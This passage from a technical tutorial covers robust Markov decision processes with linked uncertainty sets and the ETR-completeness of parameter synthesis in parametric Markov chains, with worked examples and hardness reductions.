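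Each round strictly improves the policy, so the algorithm terminates, but the only proven limit on the number of rounds is the number of memoryless policies. The algorithm runs in polynomial space, whereas an explicit translation into a game may need exponential space to store all the vertices. In the experiments, both methods needed far fewer rounds than the worst-case bound.

The experiments compared the two methods on a computer with 16 GB of memory, using $L_1$ and $L_\infty$ balls and averaging over ten random seeds. In the random models, each state had three actions, and the number of possible successors was the square root of the number of states. In the inventory problem, the range of possible demand grew with the square root of the warehouse's size. At the largest sizes the explicit translation could finish within 120 seconds, the new method was already about 10 to 100 times faster.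 An inventory model with 1,200 states has around 35 successors per action, and an interval set with 35 successors can have about 80 billion vertices.

The explicit translation was faster only on the icy grid, because each move there has three outcomes and the game is hardly larger than the original model. Parity objectives took somewhat longer than reachability objectives with both methods.

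## What changes when the uncertainty in different states or actions is linked?

If the uncertainty is linked only between the actions of one state, checking a fixed policy still takes polynomial time, but the best policy may have to randomise, sometimes with irrational probabilities. Links between different states make even checking a fixed policy NP-hard, and the best policy may need memory because past transitions give evidence about the true probabilities. A few special kinds of linked uncertainty sets avoid these difficulties, each under its own assumptions.

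### Links between the actions of one state

In an s-rectangular set, nature chooses the distributions for all actions of a state together, as one block $P_s$ from a set $\mathcal{U}_s$. For convex sets, the robust Bellman equation becomes

$$V(s) = \max_{\pi(s)} \min_{P_s \in \mathcal{U}_s} \sum_a \pi(s,a) \Big[ R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P_s(a,s')\,V(s') \Big],$$

where the maximum ranges over all ways of randomising between the actions. Ou and Bi (2024), in *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, describe nature as weaker here than under (s,a)-rectangularity, because it must commit before it sees the action. This is why the coin toss helped in the earlier example with rewards of 50 and 100.

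Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem, who named s-rectangular sets in 2013, showed that memoryless policies are sufficient if the set is convex. Grand-Clément also shows that the number of actions such a policy has to mix in a state is at most one more than the number of independent unknowns there, so with a single unknown, two actions are enough, however many are available.

In his two-state example with the optimal probability $\sqrt{3}-1$, the agent starts in a state that it wants to leave. Action $a_1$ succeeds with probability $p$ and action $a_2$ with probability $1-p$, where $p$ can be anything between 0 and 1. After a failure the agent stays where it is and tries again. The discount factor is 1/2. Including all later rewards, leaving through $a_1$ is worth 1 and leaving through $a_2$ is worth 2. If the agent plays $a_1$ with probability $x$ each time, its value is

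$$v = 2\,\frac{xp + 2(1-x)(1-p)}{1 + xp + (1-x)(1-p)}.$$

For a fixed $x$, this expression only rises or only falls as $p$ grows, so the worst case is at $p=0$ or $p=1$.

| Probability $x$ of playing $a_1$ | Value at $p=0$ | Value at $p=1$ | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.333 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| 0.73 | 0.850 | 0.844 | 0.844 |
| $\sqrt{3}-1 \approx 0.732$ | 0.845 | 0.845 | 0.845 |
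| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Always playing the same action guarantees nothing, because nature can make that action fail forever. As $x$ grows, the value at $p=0$ falls and the value at $p=1$ rises, so the best policy makes them equal:

$$\frac{4(1-x)}{2-x} = \frac{2x}{1+x}, \qquad \text{which simplifies to} \qquad x^2 + 2x - 2 = 0.$$

The only solution between 0 and 1 is $x = \sqrt{3}-1$, and the guaranteed value, $2 - 2/\sqrt{3}$, is irrational too.

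### Why the check stays easy and synthesis gets harder

For a fixed memoryless policy, nature's choice of a block in each state is still a linear problem. The duality step used for (s,a)-rectangular sets therefore gives a small linear program here too, if linear inequalities describe each block and the policy's probabilities are rational. Nature also gains nothing from mixing blocks, so replacing $\mathcal{U}_s$ with its convex hull does not change a memoryless policy's worst case.

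In robust synthesis the policy is also unknown, so the dual constraints contain products $\pi(s,a)\,V(s')$ of two unknowns, and the linear program becomes a system of polynomial equations and inequalities. Deciding whether such a system has a real solution is in ETR, and hence in PSPACE. Suilen and Pérez prove the PSPACE bound for s-rectangular polytopes by expressing the threshold question in the first-order theory of the reals, a logical language for statements about polynomials.

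The NP bound for (s,a)-rectangular sets does not carry over, because it uses the policy as the short proof of a yes-answer. When the uncertainty is linked, the optimal policy may need irrational probabilities. A rounded policy often works. In the example, setting $x = 0.73$ is enough to show that a value of 0.84 is achievable. But the closer the threshold is to the optimum, the more digits the policy may need.

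Irrational solutions rule out exact linear programs, as Zhong and Ye showed, and can also prevent robust policy iteration from being exact. If policy iteration starts from a rational policy and solves a rational linear program in each round, all its policies can stay rational, so in the example it approaches $\sqrt{3}-1$ without reaching it. Adding square roots to the arithmetic would not be enough in general, because for every $d$ some small models have optimal policies that need algebraic numbers of degree $d$. Value iteration can still approximate the solution, because it shrinks the error by the factor $\gamma$ in every round.

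### A Hamiltonian cycle inside a fixed-policy check

When the uncertainty is linked across states, nature can no longer pick the worst distribution in each state separately. Grand-Clément uses a reduction from the Hamiltonian cycle problem, adapted from a proof by Goh and colleagues (2018), to show how hard nature's problem becomes.

A directed network with $n$ nodes can be turned into a Markov decision process in which each node is a state with a single action, so only one policy exists. Nature chooses the probability of moving along each arrow. As usual, the probabilities out of each state must sum to 1. The probabilities *into* each state must also sum to 1, which links the states. Both conditions are linear, so the uncertainty set is a convex polytope with a short description. The agent starts in a state $s_0$ and earns a reward of 1 whenever it is there, including at the start.

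Nature chooses the transition probabilities to keep the agent away from $s_0$. Without the condition on incoming probabilities, it could lead the agent into a cycle that never returns to $s_0$. The condition ensures that the chain visits all states reachable from $s_0$ equally often in the long run. There are at most $n$ of these, so the agent returns to $s_0$ after at most $n$ steps on average.

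If the network has a Hamiltonian cycle, nature can send the agent around it. The agent then returns after exactly $n$ steps every time and earns

$$1 + \gamma^n + \gamma^{2n} + \dots = \frac{1}{1-\gamma^n}.$$

For $n=4$ and $\gamma = 0.9$ this is about 2.91.

No other choice by nature gives a lower total reward. If $\tau$ is the random time until the next return, the total reward is $1/(1-\mathbb{E}[\gamma^{\tau}])$, and varying $\tau$ around the same average increases it. For example, a return after 2 or 6 steps, with equal probability, also takes 4 steps on average. But the average of $0.9^2$ and $0.9^6$ is 0.671, while $0.9^4$ is 0.656, so the total reward rises to about 3.04.

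Nature can therefore reach $1/(1-\gamma^n)$ only if the agent returns after exactly $n$ steps with certainty. This implies that the network has a Hamiltonian cycle, even if nature's choice involves randomness. By a theorem of Birkhoff, any transition matrix that meets both conditions is a weighted average of matrices that send each state to exactly one successor and give each state exactly one predecessor. Each of these matrices splits the states into separate cycles. If the cycle through $s_0$ were shorter than $n$ in any of them, the agent would follow it with positive probability and return too early. So in each matrix, the cycle through $s_0$ visits all $n$ states and is a Hamiltonian cycle.

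Deciding whether some model brings the reward down to $1/(1-\gamma^n)$ is therefore NP-hard, and deciding whether the reward stays above this number in all models is coNP-hard. The agent has no choices in this construction, and the uncertainty set is convex, so the difficulty comes entirely from the links.

Solving robust MDPs with general uncertainty sets is NP-hard. Ou and Bi credit Bagnell and colleagues (2001) and Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013) with separate proofs, and sketch their own using Boolean formulas. In their proof, each clause of a formula becomes a state, and the states are linked because a variable must have the same truth value in every clause where it occurs. Without these links, an algorithm can treat each clause separately, and the problem becomes easy.

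Links between uncertain rewards cause no comparable problem. A policy's discounted reward weights each reward by the discounted number of times the agent collects it, so it is linear in the rewards. If the transition probabilities are known and the set of possible rewards is any polytope, linear programs solve both the fixed-policy check and robust synthesis. The discounted reward is generally not linear in unknown transition probabilities, because they multiply each other along a run.

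### Policies that learn which model is true

Links can also make memory valuable. In an example from Grand-Clément's notes, the agent starts in a state $s_0$ and chooses between actions $a_1$ and $a_2$. One action leads to a good state with a reward of 1, the other leads to a bad state, and both states lead back to $s_0$. The uncertainty set contains only two models, one in which $a_1$ leads to the good state and one in which $a_2$ does.

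A policy that always plays the same action earns nothing in one of the models. The best memoryless policy tosses a fair coin on every visit to $s_0$ and reaches the good state half the time, so its value is

$$\frac{1}{2} \cdot \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma^2} \approx 2.37 \quad \text{for } \gamma = 0.9.$$

A policy with memory tosses the coin only once. If the first action led to the good state, the policy repeats it forever, and otherwise it switches to the other action for good. It loses half of the first reward on average and collects every later one:

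$$\gamma\left(\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\gamma^2}{1-\gamma^2}\right) \approx 4.29.$$

An agent that knew the model from the start would earn about 4.74.

The two models differ only in the transitions out of $s_0$, so this set is s-rectangular. Memory helps because the set isn't convex. It no longer improves the worst case if we add all intermediate models, in which $a_1$ leads to the good state with probability $p$ and $a_2$ with probability $1-p$. At $p = 1/2$ both actions are equally good, so every policy earns 2.37, with or without memory. The coin-tossing policy already guarantees this amount.

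If the uncertainty is linked across states, memory can help even when the uncertainty set is convex. In another example, a process moves between two states, and the next state is the first one with probability $p$, whatever the current state and action. One action gives a reward of 0 if the process stays put and −1 if it moves. The other gives −1 if the process stays put and 1 if it moves. For $\gamma = 0.9$, the best memoryless policy guarantees about −3.33. A policy that first observes where the process goes, then guesses whether $p$ is above or below 1/2 and acts on that guess, guarantees about −2.66.

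### Finitely many candidate environments

The two-model example belongs to a class in which the uncertainty set is a list of complete models, such as one for each building where a robot might be working. Checking a memoryless policy against such a list is easy. We compute the policy's value in each model by solving a system of linear equations, then take the smallest value.

Finding a good policy is harder because the agent has to act well while still working out which environment it is in. The problem resembles a partially observable MDP whose hidden component, the environment, never changes. In the two-model example, a single observation reveals the environment. If $a_1$ instead led to the good state with probability 0.4 in one model and 0.6 in the other, with the reverse probabilities for $a_2$, each observation would change the odds between the models by a factor of only 1.5. A policy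 would then have to keep a running count of the evidence.

The problem can remain hard even when the probability of each environment is known. If nature draws the environment once from a known distribution, the problem of maximising the average reward is called a *multi-model MDP*, and Grand-Clément notes that it is intractable in general even with two environments. If nature instead draws a new environment independently at every step, past outcomes carry no information about the next draw, so the problem reduces to an ordinary MDP with the average transition probabilities, which is easy to solve. The same idea extends to *distributionally robust* MDPs, where the distribution is itself uncertain. If nature can choose the distribution independently for each state and the resulting set of average transition probabilities is compact and convex, the problem reduces to a robust MDP with an s-rectangular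 set.

### Linked sets that remain tractable

**Factor-based sets**, which the literature calls *r-rectangular*, build every transition distribution from a few shared ingredients:

$$P(s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{r} u_{sa}(i)\, w^i.$$

The weights $u_{sa}(i)$ are known. The factors $w^1, \dots, w^r$ are uncertain distributions over next states, and nature chooses each one independently from its own set. For example, a patient's next state of health may follow one distribution if the patient responds to treatment and another if not. The chance of a response is known for each treatment and state of health, but the two distributions are uncertain. All treatments and states of health share these two distributions, which links the uncertainty across states and actions.

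Such sets are tractable if they are compact and the reward in each step does not depend on the next state. Nature then minimises

$$\sum_i u_{sa}(i) \sum_{s'} w^i(s')\,V(s').$$

The weights are never negative, so the worst choice of each factor is the one with the lowest average value, and this choice is the same for every state and action. If the worst average values of the two factors are 0.6 and 0.3, the same choice of factors gives a treatment with weights 0.8 and 0.2 its worst case of 0.54 and a treatment with equal weights its worst case of 0.45.

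The links therefore do not change the worst case, so we can solve the model as if the set were (s,a)-rectangular. The coin with a shared unknown bias is not factor-based, because its worst case is 0.24, while the interval model's is 0.16.

The assumption about rewards is essential, because if rewards may depend on the next state, the fixed-policy check is NP-hard even with a single factor. Grand-Clément, who credits ChatGPT with finding the proof, shows this by reduction from the *clique* problem, which is to find a large group of nodes in a network that are all connected to each other. Nature picks one distribution over the nodes, and each next node is drawn from it independently. The agent earns 1 whenever two successive nodes are not connected, which includes drawing the same node twice. With a discount factor of 1/2, the lowest total reward nature can achieve is $1/\omega$, where $\omega$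 is the size of the largest clique. For a triangle, nature gives each node probability 1/3, so the agent earns a reward only when a node repeats, and the total is 1/3.

**Sets with a limited number of deviations** let nature depart from an estimate of the transition probabilities, assumed to be usually right, at most $K$ times during a run, each time within a rectangular set. This is known as the "lightning does not strike twice" model. An algorithm can solve it by adding to the state a count of nature's deviations so far, which multiplies the number of states by at most $K+1$. Because nature moves after seeing the action, some optimal policy is deterministic and depends only on the current state and the count.

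For the robot that keeps pushing the stiff door, suppose that each deviation replaces the estimated probabilities with the worst ones within 0.05 of them. Without deviations, the robot reaches its goal with probability 0.889. If nature can deviate once, it does so on the first push, which lowers the probability to $0.75 + 0.10 \times 0.889 \approx 0.839$. With two deviations the probability is about 0.834, and with unlimited deviations it is 0.833. The first deviation causes almost all of the decrease because the robot rarely pushes a second time.

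The model assumes that the agent can see each deviation when it happens. This is a strong assumption, because a robot can see that the door has jammed but not that a jam had become more likely.

***k*-rectangular sets** generalise this idea for problems with a fixed number of steps in which no state occurs twice. After each step, the agent learns which transition probabilities nature used there, which may narrow the possibilities for the remaining states. The set is *k*-rectangular if, for any group of remaining states, at most $k$ different sets of possibilities can result. Every s-rectangular set has $k=1$, because what the agent learns in one state does not narrow the possibilities for the others, and a limit of $K$ deviations gives $k = K+1$. The augmented model has at most $k$ times as many states as the original. But $k$ can be very large even for simple sets, such as a union of several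 s-rectangular ones.

### How close rectangularity is to a necessary condition

*Dynamic programming* uses the Bellman equation to compute the value of each state from the values of its successors. For a linked uncertainty set, the robust Bellman equation still has exactly one solution, but this solution may not be the true robust value.

When two states share an uncertain probability, the robust Bellman equation can give a value below the true worst case, even after a single step. Suppose a coin lands heads with an unknown probability $x$ between 0.4 and 0.6. An agent starts in one of two states with equal probability and flips the coin, earning 1 for heads in the first state and 1 for tails in the second. Its expected reward is $\frac{1}{2}x + \frac{1}{2}(1-x) = 0.5$, whatever $x$ is. The Bellman equation gives 0.4 because it uses the worst $x$ for each state separately, which is 0.4 in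 the first and 0.6 in the second.

Grand-Clément proves that, for a compact, convex uncertainty set, the robust Bellman equation gives the correct optimal value for all rewards, starting distributions and discount factors exactly when the set is s-rectangular. The proof follows the coin example. If a convex set is not a product of local sets, some combination of local choices lies outside it, and a linear function separates that combination from the set. Defining the rewards with this function and setting the discount factor to 0 makes the Bellman equation too pessimistic.

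A related theorem concerns policies that are optimal from every starting distribution. In models with at least two states and two actions, a compact, convex set guarantees such a policy for all rewards and discount factors exactly when it is s-rectangular. The following one-step example shows what can go wrong otherwise. In state 1 the agent's best action earns $1-p$, where $p$ is an unknown number between 0 and 1. In state 2 it can play safe and earn 0, or gamble and earn $2p-1$. An agent that starts in state 2 should play safe, because the gamble could earn −1. If it starts in either state with equal probability, playing safe guarantees an average of 0, since nature picks $p=1$. Gambling half the time in state 2 guarantees

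$$\frac{1}{2}(1-p) + \frac{1}{2} \cdot \frac{1}{2}(2p-1) = \frac{1}{4}$$

for every $p$. The value of $p$ that is worst in state 1 is best for the gamble in state 2, so the agent can hedge one state against the other. Its best action in state 2 therefore depends on whether it might have started in state 1.

The factor-based sets are consistent with these theorems because the theorems require the Bellman equation to work for all rewards, including those that depend on the next state. The deviation-limited and *k*-rectangular models instead apply the Bellman equation to an enlarged set of states, in which nature's choices are independent again.

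## Why is parameter synthesis for Markov chains as hard as solving polynomial equations over the reals?

Parameter synthesis for Markov chains is ETR-complete, which means it is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. Any polynomial, after shifting and scaling, can be written as the success probability of a small Markov chain with shared parameters. An algorithm for parameter synthesis could therefore decide whether a polynomial can equal zero, and every system of polynomial equations and inequalities reduces to that question. Conversely, the reachability probabilities of a parametric chain solve a system of polynomial equations, so a solver for such systems could also do parameter synthesis.

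This also determines how hard it is to check a policy. Fixing a memoryless policy in a parametric MDP gives a parametric Markov chain, and the policy fails its check exactly when some parameter values make the chain miss the threshold.

### The success probability as a function of the parameters

The *solution function* of a parametric chain gives the probability of reaching the target for each choice of parameter values. For the procedure that needs heads and then tails from the same coin, it is $x(1-x)$. In an example from Junges and colleagues, a chain moves straight to its target with probability $1-x$ and to an intermediate state with probability $x$. From the intermediate state, it reaches the target with probability $y$. Adding the probabilities of the two paths gives the solution function $1 - x + xy$.

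A chain without cycles has finitely many paths, so its solution function is a polynomial. With cycles, it is in general a fraction of two polynomials. Suppose a game starts with a coin that lands heads with probability $x$, and heads wins. After tails, the game flips a second coin, which lands heads with probability $y$. Heads on this coin restarts the game and tails loses it. The probability $p$ of winning satisfies $p = x + (1-x)\,y\,p$, so

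$$p = \frac{x}{1-(1-x)y}.$$

With two fair coins, the player wins with probability 2/3.

This formula can fail when a parameter value makes a transition's probability zero. If $y = 1$, the game restarts after every tails, so the player eventually wins with probability 1 for every positive $x$. At $x = 0$ the player never wins, so the probability drops from 1 to 0. *On the Complexity of Reachability in Parametric Markov Decision Processes* (Winkler, Junges and colleagues, 2019) shows that such jumps cannot happen among graph-preserving values, or anywhere in a chain without cycles. Any jump that does occur must be downwards.

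Most of the complexity results concern *simple* chains, in which every transition probability is either a constant or of the form $x$ or $1-x$ for some parameter $x$. Each parameter can then take any value from 0 to 1. If transition probabilities could be arbitrary polynomials, even finding one valid choice of parameter values would be ETR-hard. For example, if a state's only outgoing transition has probability $f$, the parameters must satisfy the polynomial equation $f = 1$.

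We can also assume that the threshold is 1/2. For any other threshold $\lambda$, we add a new starting state that moves to the old starting state with probability $1/2$, to the target with probability $(1-\lambda)/2$ and to a dead end with probability $\lambda/2$. If the old chain reaches the target with probability exactly $\lambda$, the new one reaches it with probability $\lambda/2 + (1-\lambda)/2 = 1/2$.

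### Writing the question as a polynomial system

To show that parameter synthesis is in ETR, we write the usual reachability equations but treat the parameters as unknowns too. For the game with two coins, let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the probabilities of winning from the first and the second coin. For graph-preserving values, the question "can the player win with probability at least 1/2?" becomes

$$0 < x < 1, \quad 0 < y < 1, \quad p_1 = x + (1-x)\,p_2, \quad p_2 = y\,p_1, \quad p_1 \ge \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

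The system has a solution in which both coins are fair, $p_1 = 2/3$ and $p_2 = 1/3$. If the coins' biases were known, the equations would be linear, but here they contain products of unknowns, such as $y\,p_1$, so linear programming no longer applies.

If $x$ and $y$ may also be 0 or 1, the system has false solutions. At $x = 0$ and $y = 1$, the equations reduce to $p_1 = p_2$, so a solver could report $p_1 = p_2 = 1$ for a game that nobody can win. The usual fix is to set the probability to 0 in every state that cannot reach the target. Here those states depend on the unknown parameters, so the system must also determine which states they are.

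Junges and colleagues do this with two more variables per state. The variable $q_s$ is 1 if state $s$ can reach the target and 0 otherwise, which the equation $q_s(1-q_s) = 0$ enforces. The variable $r_s$ is a rank. Target states have $q_s = 1$, and every other state obeys these rules:

- If $s$ has a transition with positive probability to a state $s'$ with $q_{s'} = 1$, then $q_s = 1$.
- If $q_s = 1$, then $s$ has such a transition to a state $s'$ with $q_{s'} = 1$ and a lower rank, $r_{s'} < r_s$.
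- If $q_s = 0$, then $p_s = 0$. Otherwise $p_s$ satisfies the usual equation.

The ranks prevent states in a cycle from having a nonzero $q_s$ only because they lead to each other. At $x = 0$ and $y = 1$, each of the two coin states leads only to the other, so each would need a lower rank than the other. This is impossible, so both have $q_s = 0$ and the probability of winning is correctly 0. Junges and colleagues merge the first two rules into a single equivalence, which works for "at least" thresholds. For "at most" thresholds, however, a solver could choose ranks that wrongly give a state $q_s = 0$ and so understate its probability.

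A chain with 1,000 states and five parameters gives about 3,000 variables in this encoding. For graph-preserving values, we can instead compute the solution function $f/g$ in advance and ask whether $f \ge g/2$ where $g$ is positive. For the game, this condition is $2x \ge 1 - (1-x)y$. This leaves only the parameters as variables, but the number of terms in $f$ and $g$ can grow exponentially with the number of parameters.

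### From a polynomial system to one polynomial

The hardness proof starts from an arbitrary system of polynomial equations and inequalities and simplifies it until a Markov chain can represent it. *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class* (Schaefer, Cardinal and Miltzow, 2024) collects the necessary steps.

Equations can replace inequalities if we add variables. For example, $x < y$ holds exactly when some $z$ satisfies $(y-x)z^2 = 1$. More variables can stand for products, so no equation needs a degree above 2. Deciding whether such a system of equations has a real solution is still ETR-complete if every variable must lie between −1 and 1.

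Now let $f_1, \dots, f_k$ be quadratic polynomials, and ask whether they are all zero at some common point. Their sum of squares

$$f = f_1^2 + \dots + f_k^2$$

has degree at most 4 and is never negative. It is at most 0 only where every $f_i$ is 0. Substituting $2x_i - 1$ for each variable moves the range from $[-1,1]$ to $[0,1]$, which is the range of a probability. The question is now whether a polynomial of degree 4 reaches zero or below somewhere on the unit cube, and this is still ETR-hard.

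### From the polynomial to a Markov chain

A path through a chain can represent a product such as $x^2y$, because a run follows it only if two flips of coin $x$ and one flip of coin $y$ all land heads. The probability of reaching the target is the sum of the probabilities of the paths that lead to it. Negative coefficients in a polynomial are an obstacle, because a path's probability cannot be negative.

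Junges and colleagues remove the minus signs with an identity from a 2019 paper by Chonev:

$$-x_1 x_2 \cdots x_d \;=\; -1 + \sum_{i=1}^{d} (1-x_i)\,x_{i+1} \cdots x_d.$$

If we flip $d$ coins with heads probabilities $x_1, \dots, x_d$, the probability that at least one lands tails is $1 - x_1 \cdots x_d$. We can also compute this probability by adding up the cases for which coin is the last to land tails. Coin $i$ is the last if it lands tails and all later coins land heads, which has probability $(1-x_i)\,x_{i+1}\cdots x_d$. Equating the two results and rearranging gives $-x_1 \cdots x_d = -1 + \sum_{i=1}^{d} (1-x_i)\,x_{i+1}\cdots x_d$, where the only negative term on the right-hand side is the constant $-1$.

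Their worked example is the polynomial $f = -2x^2y + y$. Applying the identity to $x \cdot x \cdot y$ gives

$$f = 2(1-x)xy + 2(1-x)y + 2(1-y) + y - 2.$$

Adding 2 removes the negative constant. The remaining coefficients sum to 7, so dividing by 8 turns them into probabilities. The chain starts by choosing one of four branches with these probabilities, or a dead end with the remaining 1/8. Each branch reaches the target only if its flips come out as listed.

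| Term | Probability of entering the branch | Flips that lead to the target |
|---|---|---|
| $2(1-x)xy$ | 2/8 | tails on coin $x$, heads on coin $x$, heads on coin $y$ |
| $2(1-x)y$ | 2/8 | tails on coin $x$, heads on coin $y$ |
| $2(1-y)$ | 2/8 | tails on coin $y$ |
| $y$ | 1/8 | heads on coin $y$ |

The chain reaches its target with probability $(f+2)/8$, so $f$ is at most 0 somewhere exactly when this probability is at most $2/8 = 1/4$ for some pair of coins. With two fair coins, $f = 0.25$ and the chain succeeds with probability 0.281, which is too high. With $x = y = 1$, only the last branch can succeed, so the probability is 1/8 and the answer is yes. To get the threshold 1/2, we can use the probability $(f+6)/12$ instead, and the chain then goes straight to the target with probability 4/12.

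The same steps work for every polynomial. A term of degree 4 becomes at most four branches with at most ten flips in total. A polynomial of degree 4 in ten variables has at most 1,001 terms, so its chain has at most about 10,000 states. For "at least" thresholds, we apply the construction to $-f$. To cover graph-preserving values, we start from the version of the polynomial problem that excludes 0 and 1 as variable values, which is also ETR-hard.

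The difficulty comes from using the same coin in several places. Loops and long runs are not the cause, since the resulting chains have no cycles and every run ends within five steps. If every flip in the example had its own unknown probability, nature could block all four branches and reduce the success probability to 0, and this worst case would be easy to find. With shared coins, the minimum is 1/8.

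### Strict thresholds

This proof does not work for strict thresholds, such as "below 1/2". A sum of squares is never below zero, so the answer to the strict question would always be no.

Junges and colleagues instead proved that strict thresholds are NP-hard, by encoding a Boolean formula with $m$ clauses of three literals each. Each variable has a coin. The chain flips every coin twice and fails if the results differ, so it passes this stage with certainty only if each coin always lands on the same side. It then moves to the target or to one of the clauses, each with probability $1/(m+1)$. At a clause, further parameters select a literal, and the chain flips that literal's coin again. If the literal is false, the chain fails. Otherwise, it continues with the remaining coins and starts another round.

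If some truth values satisfy the formula, suitable coins make the chain succeed with probability 1. If none do, then for any choice of coins there is a clause whose literals are each true with probability at most 1/2. In every round, the chain is then at most twice as likely to reach the target as to fail, so it succeeds with probability at most 2/3. The formula is therefore satisfiable exactly when some choice of coins makes the probability of success strictly greater than 2/3.

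This left the strict case somewhere between NP-hard and ETR-complete, and Junges and colleagues called its exact complexity open. Results about polynomials now settle it. While studying how similar a policy can make two states of an MDP, Kiefer and Tang prove in *Minimising the Probabilistic Bisimilarity Distance* (2024) that it is ETR-complete to decide whether a polynomial of degree 6 is positive somewhere on the unit cube.

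Their proof makes a strict inequality do the work of an equation. Let $q$ be a sum of squares of quadratic polynomials. If $q$ has no zero in the unit ball, then it stays above some tiny positive number throughout the ball. Showing that $q$ falls below this number is therefore enough to show that it has a zero. The number is too small to write out, because it would need exponentially many digits, but a short list of extra variables can produce it by repeated squaring:

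$$\|x\|^2 + y_k^2\,q(x) + (y_1-4)^2 + \sum_{i=2}^{k} (y_i-y_{i-1}^2)^2 < 1.$$

No term on the left can be negative, so each must be below 1. This forces $y_1 > 3$, then $y_2 > 8$, $y_3 > 63$, $y_4 > 3{,}968$ and $y_5 > 15{,}745{,}023$. The term $y_k^2\,q(x)$ must also be below 1, so with five extra variables $q(x)$ must be below about $4 \times 10^{-15}$. Another variable rescales the problem so that its solutions fit into the unit ball. Writing every variable as a difference of two numbers between 0 and 1 then moves the solutions to the unit cube.

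Kiefer and Tang then remove the minus signs with the same identity. This leaves the question of whether a sum of products of $x_i$ and $1-x_i$, with non-negative coefficients, can exceed a given number. They do not apply this to parametric chains, but dividing by the sum of the coefficients gives a chain of the kind in the table above, with six flips per branch. Parameter synthesis with a strict threshold is therefore ETR-complete, even for chains without cycles. Applying the construction to the negative of the polynomial gives the same result for "below". The result also holds for graph-preserving values, because a polynomial that exceeds a number on the boundary of the cube also exceeds it at nearby interior points.

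The necessary result about polynomials is older than the open question. Schaefer and colleagues trace it to a 2017 paper by Ouaknine and Worrell, who proved it for degree 8, and report that a later proof lowers the degree to 4.

### Models with actions

When a parametric model has actions, the difficulty of synthesis depends on who chooses them. If the designer chooses both the parameters and the policy, the problem is mostly equivalent to synthesis for Markov chains, because extra parameters can represent the choice of actions.

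Junges and colleagues prove that the problem is ETR-complete for all four comparisons when the parameters have to work for every policy. They illustrate the problem with a variant of rock-paper-scissors. The parameters are the probabilities of a player picking each move, and the actions are the opponent's moves. The player wants probabilities that keep the chance of ever losing below 90%, whatever the opponent does.

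The proof for strict thresholds starts from the ETR-hard problem of deciding whether a system of strict inequalities $f_1 < 0, \dots, f_m < 0$ has a real solution. It builds one chain for each polynomial, with shared parameters, and adds a starting state with one action leading into each chain. This gives $m$ policies, one for each starting action. Some choice of parameters makes every policy succeed with probability below 1/2 exactly when all the polynomials can be negative at the same point.

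| Parameter synthesis for | Junges and colleagues | With the later results on polynomials |
|---|---|---|
| Markov chains, "at least" or "at most" | ETR-complete, even without cycles | unchanged |
| Markov chains, "above" or "below" | NP-hard and in ETR | ETR-complete, even without cycles |
| MDPs, some policy meets the threshold | mostly equivalent to Markov chains | ETR-complete |
| MDPs, every policy meets the threshold | ETR-complete for all comparisons | unchanged |

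The results also apply to agents that cannot fully observe their state. An agent must use the same action probabilities in all states that look alike to it, so these probabilities behave like parameters shared between those states. Junges and colleagues cite an equivalence between parameter synthesis for Markov chains and finding policies with a fixed amount of memory in partially observable MDPs.

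### Guarantees for all parameter values

Each guarantee for all parameter values is the complement of a synthesis problem, meaning that yes and no change places.

The guarantee "the success probability is above 1/2 for all parameter values" fails exactly when some values give a probability of at most 1/2. Deciding whether such values exist is ETR-complete, so deciding whether the guarantee holds is complete for the complement of ETR. The weaker guarantee "at least 1/2 for all values" fails exactly when some values give a probability below 1/2. Deciding whether such values exist is the strict problem, which is also ETR-complete, so the weaker guarantee is no easier to verify in the worst case.

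The two guarantees can still have different answers. Consider a chain that enters one of three branches with probability 1/3 each. With a coin that lands heads with probability $x$, the branches require four heads in a row, tails followed by heads, and a single tails. The chain succeeds with probability

$$\frac{x^4 + (1-x)x + (1-x)}{3} = \frac{x^4 - x^2 + 1}{3}.$$

This function has its minimum, exactly 1/4, where $x^2 = 1/2$. The guarantee "at least 1/4 for every coin" is therefore true, but "above 1/4 for every coin" fails at the single value $x = 1/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.7071$. Testing fractions can never find this value because it is irrational. At $x = 0.7$, for example, the probability is about 0.25003.

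For chains without cycles, proving an "at least" guarantee means proving that a polynomial is never negative on the unit cube. Proving non-negativity can remain hard even when the polynomial's form is restricted. *Problems from Optimization and Computational Algebra Equivalent to Hilbert's Nullstellensatz* (2025) shows that deciding non-negativity is complete for the complement of ETR even for *biquadratic forms*, in which every term multiplies two variables from one group by two from another.

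### What ETR-completeness means in practice

An algorithm for an NP problem can try short candidate solutions, and a solver for Boolean formulas does this efficiently. But the three-branch chain has only one solution for "at most 1/4", which is irrational. An exact solver would have to represent it indirectly, for example as the positive root of $2x^2 = 1$.

With strict thresholds, solutions don't have to be irrational, because any solution has fractions close to it that are also solutions. But these fractions can take a huge number of digits to write down. In Kiefer and Tang's construction, the rescaling variable is the difference between two of the coins' probabilities, and it must be small enough to shrink the huge number $y_k$ to at most 1. With $k = 20$, the two probabilities must differ, but by at most $2^{-524{,}288}$. Writing them both down therefore takes more than 500,000 binary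 digits, and each further squaring doubles this number.

Neither fact proves that ETR is larger than NP, since some cleverer kind of short proof might exist. Schaefer and colleagues write that researchers usually consider the two classes unlikely to be equal. *Constrained Nonnegative Gram Feasibility is ∃ℝ-Complete* (March 2026) still gives NP as the known lower bound on ETR and PSPACE as the known upper bound. Any extra difficulty would come from multiplication. *Beyond the Existential Theory of the Reals* (Schaefer and Štefankovič, 2022) cites a result of Sontag that the class is exactly NP if the formulas may use addition but not multiplication. Parametric chains need multiplication because the probability of a path is the product of its transition probabilities.

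Because ETR lies within PSPACE, the memory needed stays polynomial, for guarantees as well as for synthesis. The running time is the bigger problem. According to *Optimal Curve Straightening is ∃ℝ-Complete* (2019), the fastest known algorithm, due to Renegar, takes time

$$(nd)^{O(N)}$$

for $n$ comparisons between polynomials of degree at most $d$ in $N$ variables. Suppose that $nd = 1{,}000$ and that the exponent is simply $N$. Five variables then take $10^{15}$ steps and ten variables take $10^{30}$. This is why it matters whether an encoding has variables for every state or only for the parameters, and why the problem for Markov chains is in P when the number of parameters is fixed.

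These bounds describe the hardest instances, and many practical models are far easier. The survey *Parameter Synthesis in Markov Models* (Jansen, Junges and Katoen, 2022) reports that algorithms can automatically analyse models with millions of states and thousands of parameters.

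## Which parametric problems are tractable, and how do algorithms handle the rest?

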